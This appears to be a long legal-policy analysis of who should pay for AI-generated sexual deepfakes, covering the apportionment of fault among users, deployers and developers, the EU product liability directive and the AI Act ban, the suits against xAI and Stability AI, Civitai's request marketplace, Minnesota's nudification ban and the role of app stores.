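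Participant A assigned the machine's whole share to the deployer. Participant B divided it among everyone in proportion to the fault they already had. Participant C assigned it to the victim and the user, and even reduced the deployer's share.

The paper uses two measures because it is debatable whether B did anything odd. Among the verdicts that had blamed the AI system, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim in 73% of cases when compared with A's approach, and in 27% when compared with B's. The lower figure is safer to rely on because spreading a missing party's share in proportion is common in American law. By either measure, the victim often loses money because the user who takes on the extra blame usually has less to pay with.

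### Joint and several liability

The paper's remedy is joint and several liability for deployers and users who failed to take reasonable care with generative AI. Nevada and Oregon generally limit negligent defendants to their own shares of the damages, but already keep joint and several liability for some kinds of pollution. The rule would not help a victim when jurors shift the blame to her alone, as they did in 24% of the verdicts that blamed the AI system, because courts subtract her share from the award first.

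The third phase tested whether jurors would assign fault to a blameless company so that the victim would be paid. The researchers explained joint and several liability, under which a small change in the percentages of fault made a large difference to the payout, and a calculator showed participants the result as they entered their figures. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the threshold for the larger payout, against 3 of 131 in a comparison group that had not been told about the rule. The explanation raised the share of verdicts favourable to the victim by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, though the data are compatible with an increase of up to 7.5 points.

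This is only moderately reassuring, because the participants did not know whether any party could pay. American courts usually keep evidence of ability to pay from juries too, but a real jury would already know that SpaceX is richer than a man from a small town in South Carolina.

More importantly, the scenarios all concerned unintended harm, and none involved an abusive image. The proposal also covers only unintentional acts. Jurors would surely put far more of the blame on someone who set out to humiliate a colleague, which makes the choice of rule matter more. Suppose they give the user 95% of the fault and a deployer that ran no filter 5%. If each pays only its share, the deployer owes $500 for each $10,000 image. In the photo-editing example, with 1,000 harmful images a month, it owes $0.5m. The filter costs $0.7m, so the deployer would save money by buying it only if its share of the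 fault exceeded 7%. Under joint and several liability, even a 5% share exposes the deployer to nearly the whole $10m, so it would buy the filter.

The American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment (2000) recommends that a defendant who negligently failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong be liable for the wrongdoer's share of the damages as well as its own. Not every state follows this rule, but it fits a deployer that knew people were using its app to make sexual deepfakes and did nothing.

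The cost falls hardest on small firms. Under joint and several liability, a deployer with 1% of the fault for a $100,000 injury may have to pay $99,000 if the victim is also 1% at fault and the user has no money. The paper accepts that this may slow small developers and deployers down, but argues that stronger incentives to prevent harm justify it. A firm can avoid liability by taking reasonable care, so the burden is fair if the firm can tell what reasonable care is. That is hard for a small image app to tell, because developers publish so little about the error rates of their checks.

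A very small firm may not respond to the rule. A deployer with $500,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so it has no financial reason to spend $700,000 on a filter, whatever its share of the fault. The 1,000 victims would collect $500 each. Like its users, the deployer is judgment-proof, so a victim who wants full compensation has to seek it from the developer.

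## Product liability for sexual deepfakes: an American proposal and the EU directive

Product liability law offers one way to hold developers liable. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) argue in *Deepfake Liability* that American courts should apply it to companies whose software makes sexual deepfakes, instead of waiting for Congress. The EU has already adopted a directive that treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

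### The argument for suing the maker

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues start from a 2019 article by the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who found serious obstacles to suing either users or hosts. There are too many users to pursue. Some live abroad, many are teenagers without money, and most are anonymous. Section 230 protects the hosts, and Congress seems unlikely to change it soon.

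That leaves the companies that develop and deploy the generators. Chesney and Citron did not discuss them, understandably, since in 2019 a convincing deepfake still took some skill. Now a child can make one with an ordinary app. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues think it is both fair and efficient to make these companies pay for the harm, because they made deepfakes this easy to create, profit from the software, and can change it.

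Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues are too confident in stating that Section 230 does not protect these companies, because xAI and its victims are still arguing the point. A footnote in the paper itself lists the immunity as a likely obstacle when a company publishes its code.

They argue that a generator has a design defect if anyone can use it to make a sexual deepfake of an identifiable person instantly, anonymously and without leaving a trace. They want courts to apply this standard now, until regulators write a similar one.

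### Tracing the user and protecting identifiable people

On this view, a safe generator lets investigators trace a sexual picture to whoever made it and does not put identifiable people in sexual pictures.

To trace a picture to the user who requested it, a company could make users register, record the internet address behind each request, or hide a watermark in the picture that points to the user's account. Synthesia, which sells software for making videos with AI presenters, began marking its videos with information about where and how users made them after some people used the software to spread misinformation. It also keeps a record of every video. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would require tracing only for pictures of real people, since there is no need to know who requested a picture of, for example, an armchair shaped like an avocado.

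To protect identifiable people, they suggest that software should make sexual pictures only from written prompts, never from an uploaded photograph. This would help the colleague in the earlier example, whose face the model has never learned. It would do less for a film star whose face appears thousands of times in the training data, because the user can type her name, so the company would have to block names as well. The rule would also stop adults from making sexual pictures of themselves, which harms nobody.

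It isn't clear whether a company needs both features. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues write at one point that sexual output should be traceable, should not show an identifiable person, "or possibly both". If tracing alone is enough, the software can still make the picture, and the victim may trace it to a teenager who has no money to pay damages.

A company that reasonably adopts the safeguards owes nothing, even if someone is still harmed. The proposal therefore works much like negligence, with the two features as the standard of care. In the photo-editing example, a deployer that ran its filter would owe nothing for the 200 harmful edits that got through each month. The victims could sue only the users, who each have $2,000 to cover a $10,000 loss. Under residual-manufacturer liability, the company would pay the other $8,000 but pass that cost on to customers who do no harm.

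### Bystanders, damages and profits

Product liability once protected only a product's buyers. Most American courts now recognise a duty to anyone the maker could foresee harming, including bystanders. Makers can easily foresee harm to the women and girls in sexual deepfakes. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* cites a 2023 count in which 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic and 99% of the people targeted in those were women.

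Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues compare the maker to someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground. That person may owe damages to the victim and also to the child who fired the gun and has to live with it. They suggest that a court could similarly let a user sue over software that exposed him to legal trouble. This might be reasonable for a 13-year-old who did not understand what he was doing, but it would be perverse for an adult who set out to humiliate somebody.

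Damages are a harder problem because courts usually award money for emotional harm in product cases only if it follows from a physical injury, which a deepfake does not cause. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues answer that this limit exists to prevent an unmanageable number of claims, and that a deepfake has a small, definite class of victims because only the person shown can sue. That is a sensible reason for an exception, but a court would have to agree.

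The victim could instead ask for the company's profits, a remedy called disgorgement. The court could measure these as the money the company saved by leaving out the safeguards, or as everything it earned from the unsafe product.

Neither measure gives good incentives. Suppose the photo-editing company skips its $0.7m filter and courts make it hand over the saving. Even if it is certain to lose in court, it breaks even. If victims succeed only half the time, it expects to pay $0.35m, so it gains by skipping the filter. Taking all the profits would deter the company more, but the amount would not depend on the harm. A very popular app with five victims would pay far more than an obscure one with five hundred. Ordinary damages are a better measure, and would cost the company up to $8m more a month without the filter.

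### Whether the maker is the cheapest cost avoider

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue that users are a poor choice of cheapest cost avoider because they have little control over AI tools and would need endless safety education. That is a good reason to hold a tool's maker liable for users' mistakes, but people don't need safety education to refrain from making fake nude images of a colleague. A better argument against relying on user liability for sexual deepfakes is that users are often anonymous or unable to pay, which explains why the threat of damages rarely deters them.

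They also rely on Sharkey, who argues that AI developers are the cheapest cost avoiders because they are best placed to know about their products' defects. Sharkey had applied this test to online platforms in a 2022 article. Amazon can check the firms that sell on its site and remove dangerous items, even though it does not design their goods. In *Loomis v. Amazon.com* (2021), a case about a hoverboard that caught fire, one of the California appeal judges supported liability on this ground.

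Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues don't make the cost comparison Sharkey's test requires. They assert that companies can easily change their software, but don't estimate what either safeguard costs or how many images it would stop. On disgorgement, they say nearly the opposite, that companies face high costs for research, development and training.

They may still be right about blocking. Tests of hosted generators gave rough cost estimates of 11 cents to $246 for each harmful edit refused, which is small compared with the harm. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for tracing.

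The American proposal also treats developers and deployers as a single maker, which works for a company that is both. But when an app company rents its model from a developer, the app company mostly controls the two safeguards. The developer can add conditions to its contract and refuse requests on its own computers, but it may identify the user only by a number. Sharkey's point about knowledge favours holding the developer liable for weaknesses in the model itself, such as a tendency to undress people when nobody asked for it.

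A related proposal, aimed mainly at voice cloning, would place liability by default on the firms that train large generative models and sell access to them. These firms control the data, the model and the safety settings. They could reduce their liability by giving unidentified users only thoroughly tested features, and by keeping records that link registered users to their prompts and results. Such records would shift most of the liability to the user.

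Reducing liability for companies that keep records is risky. Suppose the photo-editing company keeps perfect records and so owes nothing. If the records raise a user's chance of paying from 1% to 10%, his expected payment rises from $20 to $200, and he has good reason not to order a picture worth $50 to him. If the chance rises only to 2%, his expected payment is $40 and he still has reason to order it, while the company no longer has a financial reason to run its filter. The proposal reduces this risk by requiring a firm that learns of misuse to stop the same content from appearing again. It would be safer to count records as one part of reasonable care and not as a substitute for blocking.

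### Friction, and the price of tracing

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues accept that determined users will get round any safeguard. They aim to add friction, small obstacles that make an act less convenient. They predict that friction will deter the vast majority of users, who make sexual deepfakes casually, and that tracing will deter users further by making them fear exposure.

They give no figures for this, but friction doesn't have to work very well to be worthwhile. If registration and a warning caused users of the photo-editing service 10 cents' worth of annoyance per edit, the total would be $100,000 a month. At $10,000 of harm per image, preventing ten of the 1,000 harmful edits would offset that. If the annoyance were worth $1 an edit, preventing 100 would be enough.

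The Grok episode supports part of their prediction, because the number of pictures rose sharply around the time X made editing easier, though Musk's promotion probably helped too. It also casts doubt on the idea that fear of exposure deters users, because many people made their requests publicly from their own X accounts. Some of those accounts were no doubt pseudonymous, and perhaps users would have hesitated if they had expected their employer or the police to see the request.

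Tracing threatens privacy in a way that friction alone does not. A log of who made which picture would interest blackmailers, divorce lawyers and governments, and someone making a satirical picture of a dictator has good reason to stay anonymous. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues acknowledge that tracing may discourage creative work, so they limit it to pictures of real people. But the software has to examine every picture to identify those. They also mention registration with government identity papers, which would burden harmless users much more than registration with an e-mail address.

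If a picture carries a code that the company can match to an account, a court can order the company to identify the user when a victim sues. This gives the victim most of the benefit of putting the maker's name in the picture and exposes far less about everyone else, since anyone who receives a picture with a name in it can read the name. Editing the file may also remove the name. Software can strip out hidden watermarks too, but few teenagers will go to that trouble.

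### Obstacles in American courts

Product liability applies only to products, and American law has not settled whether software is a product. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially, a definition that fits apps poorly.

Some courts have stretched the definition of a product to cover apps. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide. The federal trial court held that the app was a product as far as her claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expression inside it. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues also cite a 2022 ruling that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product and a 2024 recommendation that reached the same conclusion about the dating app Grindr. All three come from trial courts in Florida, so none binds a judge in California or New York.

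Under the distinction in *Garcia*, a deepfake victim who complained that the picture was humiliating would be attacking its content. She would have a better chance if she complained that the app accepted a stranger's photograph, ran no check on the result and kept no record of who ordered it.

The user's crime is another obstacle, because courts often hold that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation between a careless defendant and the victim. An established exception covers crimes that the defendant should have guarded against, as when a landlord ignores a broken lock and a burglar attacks the tenant. A missing abuse filter fits this exception well, because the filter's purpose is to stop abusers.

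The comparison to a loaded gun left in a playground is weaker, because a small child who fires a gun is not a criminal, while someone who requests and publishes a sexual deepfake may well be. Even so, the provider of a hosted generator is easier to blame than a gun maker, because it carries out the request itself.

The company can also argue that a better design would not have spared the victim, because the user would have gone to another app. The claim about friction helps answer this argument, because a refusal would probably have stopped this user if most abusers are casual.

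The victim must then show what a reasonable design would have been. According to Baldocchi, who discusses Ashley St. Clair's suit against xAI, New York requires a plaintiff to prove that the design was not reasonably safe and was a substantial factor in her injury. The jury weighs the product's usefulness against its danger. An app that only undresses people in photographs has almost no usefulness. A general photo editor has many legitimate uses, so its victims should argue that the lack of a filter is the defect, not the editor as a whole. Baldocchi ends by suggesting that deepfake technology itself may be defective and due for recall, which would be much harder to prove.

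New York courts also judge a product by its condition when it left the seller's hands. A hosted generator stays under the seller's control, and the seller may change its filters every week. A court would have to choose the date on which to judge the generator, and the day of the harmful request seems the obvious choice.

The remaining obstacle is the First Amendment, which limits damages awards as well as statutes. A company can argue that a rule about sexual images singles out speech for its content. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues worry about this mainly for political images, where they concede that their theory may fail. Their rule for sexual images is fairly narrow because it covers only identifiable people. An exception for people who consent would make it narrower and easier to defend.

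### The EU's revised directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, removes several of these obstacles. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The 1985 rules still govern products that reach the market before that date.

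Under the EU directive, software is now a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on a remote server, and AI developers count as manufacturers. Information is not a product, so the directive covers an image generator but not the pictures it makes.

Under the EU directive, the injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. Unlike the American risk-utility test, the directive does not formally require her to present a safer design and show that it was worth its cost, but in practice a court deciding what the public may expect will probably want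 to know what filters exist. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

Under the EU directive, any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product can claim compensation, including a bystander. The manufacturer's liability stays the same if a third party's act, such as a user's crime, contributes to the damage along with the defect. The drafters wrote this rule with a hacker who exploits a security flaw in mind.

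If an app company builds in a defective model that makes its app defective, the victim can sue both the app company and the model's developer, and collect the full amount from either. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or the app company's instructions. An app company that switches off a developer's moderation setting would therefore probably be the only one liable. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative.

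A company that uses a very small software firm's component can agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from that firm after compensating a victim. The victim can still sue the small firm, and no contract or national law can cap what a company owes her.

The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. The exemption ends if the supplier charges for the software, or provides it in exchange for personal data used for anything beyond improving its security or compatibility. If a company builds an exempt model into a commercial app, the company, not the model's developer, is liable for the model's defects.

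Recoverable losses are limited to death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. Invasion of privacy, discrimination and purely financial loss are not recoverable on their own, though victims can still bring claims for them under other laws.

Because victims know so little about how software works, the directive eases the burden of proof:

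- Once the victim has presented a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctions.
- If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

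The company can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that the defect arose after the product's release, but not if the defect lies in software the company still controls, which includes most hosted generators. The company also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific knowledge of the time, but no image company could plausibly claim this about sexual deepfakes in 2026. Victims normally have three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

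### The EU ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) goes further by banning some image generators. It adds two prohibitions to the AI Act that apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent. The other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained neither prohibition. The Council and the European Parliament added them in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

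A company breaks the ban if its system is intended to make such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has no reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. The safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and images, and acting on complaints. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk, including the risk that users get round them without significant technical changes. Under the AI Act, a "provider" includes an app company that markets a system under its own name, even if another firm trained the model.

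This resembles the standard that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues want American judges to develop, with two differences. The EU allows sexual pictures of people who consent, but a system intended to make them must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. The EU also doesn't require companies to be able to identify the user. A separate rule in the AI Act makes companies mark pictures as AI-generated, but the mark doesn't have to show who requested them.

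The ban applies only if intimate parts are visible or the picture shows sexual activity, so it does not cover an ordinary bikini picture, the most common request to Grok in January. It probably does not cover private abusers either, so criminal law has to deal with them. The ban on use applies to what the AI Act calls a deployer, and the definition given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices* leaves out people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity.

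Fines for prohibited AI practices can reach €35 million or, if higher, 7% of a large company's worldwide turnover. Victims do not receive this money, but they keep any claims they have under national law, and the ban may strengthen a claim under the directive.

### One claim under the directive

Suppose the colleague in the photograph lives in Madrid. In February 2027 a company launches a photo-editing app built on a model it rents from a developer. A co-worker uploads her picture, gets a realistic nude version and sends it around the office. The app doesn't check uploaded photographs or the images it produces.

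The app is a product and reached the market after the deadline. If it had been on sale since the summer of 2026, the 1985 rules would apply, unless the company had substantially modified it since. An update counts as substantial if it meets the criteria in product safety law. If that law sets no criteria, the update must change what the product does in a way the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and must increase the danger. A new feature for editing strangers' photographs might qualify, but a routine update would not.

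She can argue that the app is defective because the public is entitled to expect it not to undress real people on request. The company will reply that the co-worker abused it. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, but the European Union's examples are a machine operator losing concentration and the ordinary behaviour of children. Deliberately humiliating a colleague is not much like either. The passage about hackers supports her case, though it assumes that the product is already defective.

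The ban may fill this gap. If the app broke the ban, she can argue that it violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm, and ask the court to presume a defect. It is unclear whether judges will regard the AI Act's prohibitions as product safety rules in this sense. She could not make this argument if the co-worker had asked for a bikini picture.

She also has to know which app made the picture. The directive obliges the company she sues to hand over evidence, but it doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties. If the co-worker won't say what he used, she needs the police, national rules on evidence or a mark in the file to identify the app. The tracing that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues recommend would therefore be useful in Europe too.

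The claim is most likely to fail on damage. If a doctor diagnoses her with depression, she can recover the cost of therapy and her lost wages, and compensation for her suffering if Spanish law allows it. If she is humiliated, angry and afraid to go to work but has no recognised illness, she cannot recover anything under the directive. She would have to rely on data protection law or on Spanish privacy and image rules, without the directive's help with proof.

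This limit weakens deterrence as well as compensation. If a fifth of the victims in the photo-editing example become ill and only two in five of those sue for the full $10,000, the filter saves the deployer $0.64m a month, less than the $0.7m it costs. Deterrence then depends on the threat of a fine.

If she wins and the app company has no money, she can sue the developer, which is liable if its model was defective and made the app defective. The developer will argue that it supplied a general model and that the app company should have checked the uploads. If that defence succeeds, or if the app company took its model from a free, non-commercial release, there may be nobody who is both liable to her under the directive and able to pay. Member states may choose to set up compensation funds for such cases.

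## Apps built on Stability AI's open models

The three Tennessee girls who sued xAI in March 2026 face a similar gap under American law. The man who made sexual images from their school photographs used another company's app, which their lawyers at first traced to Grok. Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of their two law firms, accused xAI of profiting from such images "including through third-party app licensing". In July the lawyers amended the complaint to add Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image models, as a defendant, alleging that the app relied on its tools. Both allegations may be true, since an app can use several models. But victims can't tell from a picture whose model made it, so others will also have trouble identifying the developer.

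Police have arrested the user, and the plaintiffs have not sued the app's operator. The remaining party, Stability AI, published its model files and generally cannot see what people do with them.

### The allegations about loosened restrictions

Lieff Cabraser now wants to represent two nationwide classes, one against xAI and one against Stability AI. The class against Stability AI would include everyone in the United States whose childhood photographs were used to make sexual images with apps built on its models. The claims against the two companies are much the same and include negligence and defective design. If a thousand people proved the claim that carries a fixed $150,000 award, those awards alone would total $150 million. The plaintiffs also want punitive damages and an order for better safeguards.

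Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion model in August 2022 under a licence, with a filter for sexual images that anyone who downloaded the files could switch off. The training images came from a huge collection gathered from the web, which a 2023 Stanford study found contained explicit material, including child abuse images, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. When it released version 2 in November 2022, Stability AI said it had filtered sexual images out of the training data, and some users were angry. Plaintiffs in a class action allege that the company then dropped the stronger restrictions from its next release to win those users back. "They knew exactly how to rein this behavior in," their lawyer Annika Martin told NPR, in a report carried as Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*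 (2026).

Stability AI replied that it has robust safeguards and that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong". It did not explain the change between versions. The court does not seem to have ruled on the claims against the company as of early December.

The plaintiffs' claim that Stability AI knew in 2022 that its training data contained abuse images looks hard to prove, since the Stanford study came out in 2023. They don't need to prove actual knowledge to show negligence, and anyone who collects pictures from the web without filtering them should expect some to be pornographic.

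The allegation about loosened restrictions is stronger. Plaintiffs usually have to argue over a hypothetical safer design, but here the defendant built one and released it. The drawback of that design was its unpopularity. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that people used version 2 much less than the versions before and after it. But users also disliked version 2 because it was worse at imitating named artists, so the filtering explains only part of its unpopularity.

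Causation is harder to prove. If the app ran on a version 1 model, the later loosening did not contribute to the girls' injuries. If it ran on a later version, Stability AI can argue that the app company would otherwise have used version 1, which was still on thousands of computers. It can also argue that the app company, or someone in between, altered the model after Stability AI released it. American product law often accepts that defence when the maker could not have foreseen the alteration. But by 2023 undressing apps had spread widely, so a developer of image models would have struggled to call such alterations unforeseeable.

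### What an open-weight developer can control

An open-weight developer has to take all its precautions before release. It can filter the training data, train the model further, attach licence terms and withhold capabilities, for example by releasing a model that generates images from text prompts while keeping the photo editor on its own servers.

Kamachee and colleagues compare OpenAI and Stability AI, which took opposite approaches in 2022. OpenAI kept DALL·E 2 on its own computers, filtered sexual images out of the training data, checked prompts and results, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers found ways around some of these measures, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL·E 2 to make sexual deepfakes of specific people on a large scale. Altered versions of the first Stable Diffusion models became effective tools for making such deepfakes. The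 comparison can't show how much of the protection came from hosting and how much from filtering, because OpenAI did both.

Kamachee and colleagues call licence terms effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model. That is plainly right for an anonymous abuser, but a licence might still help against an identifiable company that builds a commercial product on the model, if the developer looks for such companies.

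### How well filtering survives alteration

Filtering the training data is harder to undo than shipping a filter with the model files, because someone has to add back what the developer removed, but people do add it back. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of undressed images on the forum 4chan, attributes 42.4% of the still images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model from Alibaba. Wan's developers reported filtering all inappropriate content from their training data.

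The history of Stable Diffusion gives some support to filtering. Kamachee and colleagues found that a later version produced a higher proportion of sexual content than the filtered version 2 did. Comparing proportions accounts for version 2 having fewer users, but not for people who went back to version 1 to make sexual pictures, and complaints about version 2 suggest that some did. The filter may therefore have moved abuse to version 1 more than it prevented it.

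Similar doubts apply to the counts for video models. Mochi 1, another open-weight model, accounted for 13.6% of the search hits for ordinary video models on a large model-sharing site and its archive, but only 0.7% of the hits for sexual ones. Wan accounted for 41% of the ordinary hits and 62% of the sexual ones. Anyone could download either model, so the large difference came from the models themselves or the people who adapted them. The search hits aren't enough to tell whether the cause was the training data or the quality of the videos.

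Kamachee and colleagues concede that no defence is perfect but argue that friction still reduces harm. On a hosted service, registration and refusals slow each user down every time. When the developer of an open model filters its training data, only one skilled person has to undo the work, and everyone else can download the result. To use invented figures, if restoring the missing ability costs $5,000 and 10,000 people use the altered model, the cost is 50 cents per user. Filtering is a much better obstacle if the altered model is hard to find, which depends on the sites where people share models.

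### Civitai and the market for requests

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) identified over 34,000 downloadable model variants meant to produce images of particular real people, 96% of them women. They searched Hugging Face, a general library of AI models, and Civitai, an American site for sharing image models and pictures, which had about 3 million registered users by November 2024. Most of the variants were small add-on files that teach an existing model one new thing, such as a face.

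Civitai also let users pay others to make pictures or models for them. On its Bounties page, a user described the request, attached examples and offered a reward in the site's own currency, worth a dollar per thousand units. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. They used an AI model to find likely requests for deepfakes of real people and checked each one by hand. They confirmed 323, of which 289 (90%) targeted women, many of them celebrities.

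Only 24 of the 323 requests included example pictures that Civitai had rated as adult, so most did not openly break its rules against explicit deepfakes. But a file that reproduces a woman's face works just as well in a model that makes sexual pictures, and the buyer doesn't have to tell anyone what it is for.

Civitai could have checked these requests at little expense. The marketplace received about ten a day, few enough for one person to read, and about five a week asked for deepfakes. A small group of users made a disproportionate number of those, so suspending a few accounts would have greatly reduced them. Under Calabresi's test, Civitai was a better party to hold liable for these requests than Stability AI, which knew nothing about them. But under American law, Section 230 is more likely to protect Civitai than Stability AI.

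In May 2025 Civitai banned all models and images of real people, explaining that it had to do so to continue talks with companies that might process its card payments. Pressure from payment firms thus closed the largest open marketplace for models of real people without a lawsuit or a new regulation. The ban did not destroy the files, and Kamachee and colleagues later included in their counts a separate site created to archive Civitai's models where Civitai's moderators cannot remove them.

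A payment firm can act quickly against a site because a site that can't take cards loses most of its income. Nobody has to prove anything in court first, which helps victims but endangers lawful businesses. A firm that has to pay for abuse but earns only a small fee from each honest customer has a strong incentive to drop whole categories of customers, including adults selling legal pictures of themselves.

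### The apps and their operators

Most abusers use a website or app instead of training a model themselves. Louk (2026), a San Francisco deputy city attorney writing in a personal capacity, dates the spread of these services to 2023 in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, after people retrained freely available models for the purpose. By September 2023, 34 providers together had over 24 million visitors a month.

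Estimates of the apps' income vary enormously. The researchers Alexios Mantzarlis and Santiago Lakatos examined 85 undressing sites in 2025 and estimated that together they might earn up to $36 million a year, an average of about $420,000 each. Some services' pricing shows that they know what customers want. In one survey that Louk cites, seven of twenty services watermarked their pictures and sold the watermark's removal to customers on the most expensive subscription.

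Operators are hard to find, and a new site is cheap to set up. In a Pennsylvania suit, 13 female students and 18 parents allege that two boys at a private school used AI services to make about 350 sexual images of at least 59 girls. The families sued the school and several unnamed AI companies in June 2026, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*. They say both boys have pleaded guilty. The latest complaint, of November 23, still calls the companies "John Doe AI Companies 1-10", according to Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026). Two and a half years after the last of the images, the victims have not publicly named any of the companies.

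Public authorities have done somewhat better. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular sites in August 2024. By the following June, ten sites had gone offline or stopped serving California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. That was about three months' income for an average site by the estimate above, so the penalty alone would do little to deter a new one. Meta sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025 for repeatedly evading its checks to advertise undressing apps. A court order can bar such a company from advertising with Meta, but it can come back under another name.

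### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota aimed its ban at operators. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users make a realistic picture of an identifiable person's intimate parts that the original photograph did not show. It also forbids advertising such a service. A victim can sue for up to three times their losses, including mental anguish, plus punitive damages and legal fees. Any civil penalties the state collects go to services for crime victims.

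The ban exempts software that requires "technical skill" from the user, defined as substantial individual skill and judgment in controlling the result. The exemption seems designed for editing programs such as Photoshop. It probably also covers a developer that publishes raw model files, because the person who turns them into an undressing tool supplies the skill. An app built on those files needs no skill to use, so its operator is liable. A developer could also argue that it no longer owns or controls a copy once someone else downloads it.

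Minnesota lawmakers passed the state's ban on AI nudification by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The federal trial judge refused to block the ban, partly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and so could hardly claim an emergency. An appeals court suspended it in October in one sentence and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is not yet clear whether free speech, the size of the penalty or something else persuaded the judges.

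Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) calls Minnesota's ban very badly drafted, and two omissions support that view. Unlike the EU's ban, it has no exception for pictures whose subject consented or for companies whose reasonable safeguards failed. Adding both would make the law easier to defend and give companies a better incentive, since a company that pays the same whether or not it runs a filter can avoid liability only by withdrawing the feature.

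The drafting makes little difference for operators who are hard to find. Minnesota courts can hear a case whenever the victim lives in the state, but a judgment against an unknown company abroad is worth little. Identifiable companies with assets, such as xAI, are the most likely to obey or go to court.

### App stores and advertising

Phone apps usually reach users through Apple or Google, and both companies have the money to pay damages. *Apple and Google Must Answer for "Nudify" Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, an advocacy group, that put the two companies' revenue from undressing apps at $3.9 billion. Sherman works for UltraViolet, which campaigns for women's rights. The figure is presumably customers' total spending on all the apps counted, because if it were the stores' commission, at no more than 30%, the apps would have taken at least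 $13 billion. It also covers more than undressing, since it includes Grok, which people pay for to do many other things.

Still, the app stores could do more. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, Tate (2026) reported in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. California had amended its law in 2025 to extend liability to platforms that help people create sexual deepfakes and to let city attorneys enforce it. In December Sherman wrote that the stores still offered Grok, and that Wired magazine had found a network of more than 400 apps that could be used to make deepfakes. Many of those looked like ordinary photo tools, so a store's reviewers can't find the feature by reading an app's description. They would have to upload test photographs and request a prohibited image. This would take some work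 for each app and each update, but far less than if millions of parents had to check for themselves.

The stores and payment firms also know whom they pay, and that information may be their most useful contribution, since the Pennsylvania families lack it. A court could require a store to name an app's operator to a victim with a plausible claim, and make the store pay only if it had never checked the operator's identity. This rule would put little burden on honest developers, and the hoverboard case against Amazon is a fair precedent for it.

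Neither measure reaches websites or private chat groups. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found 52 groups on the messaging service Telegram that led people to undressing services, with at least a million users in total. It also saw links promoting these services on other platforms rise more than 2,000% during 2023. Advertising firms can cut the number of casual visitors, but people who already know a service's address don't need an advert to find it.

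### The case for and against charging the developer

If the user can't pay damages and nobody can find the operator, the developer may be the only party left who can. Residual liability, which worked well for xAI, would then make Stability AI cover whatever the user and the app company leave unpaid. There is also a reasonable argument for this beyond compensation. Kamachee and colleagues point out that a handful of models lie behind most of the abuse they studied, so decisions by a few companies affect everyone downstream. The developer also chooses to train on sexual pictures, which a general image tool doesn't need in the way a kitchen knife needs to be sharp.

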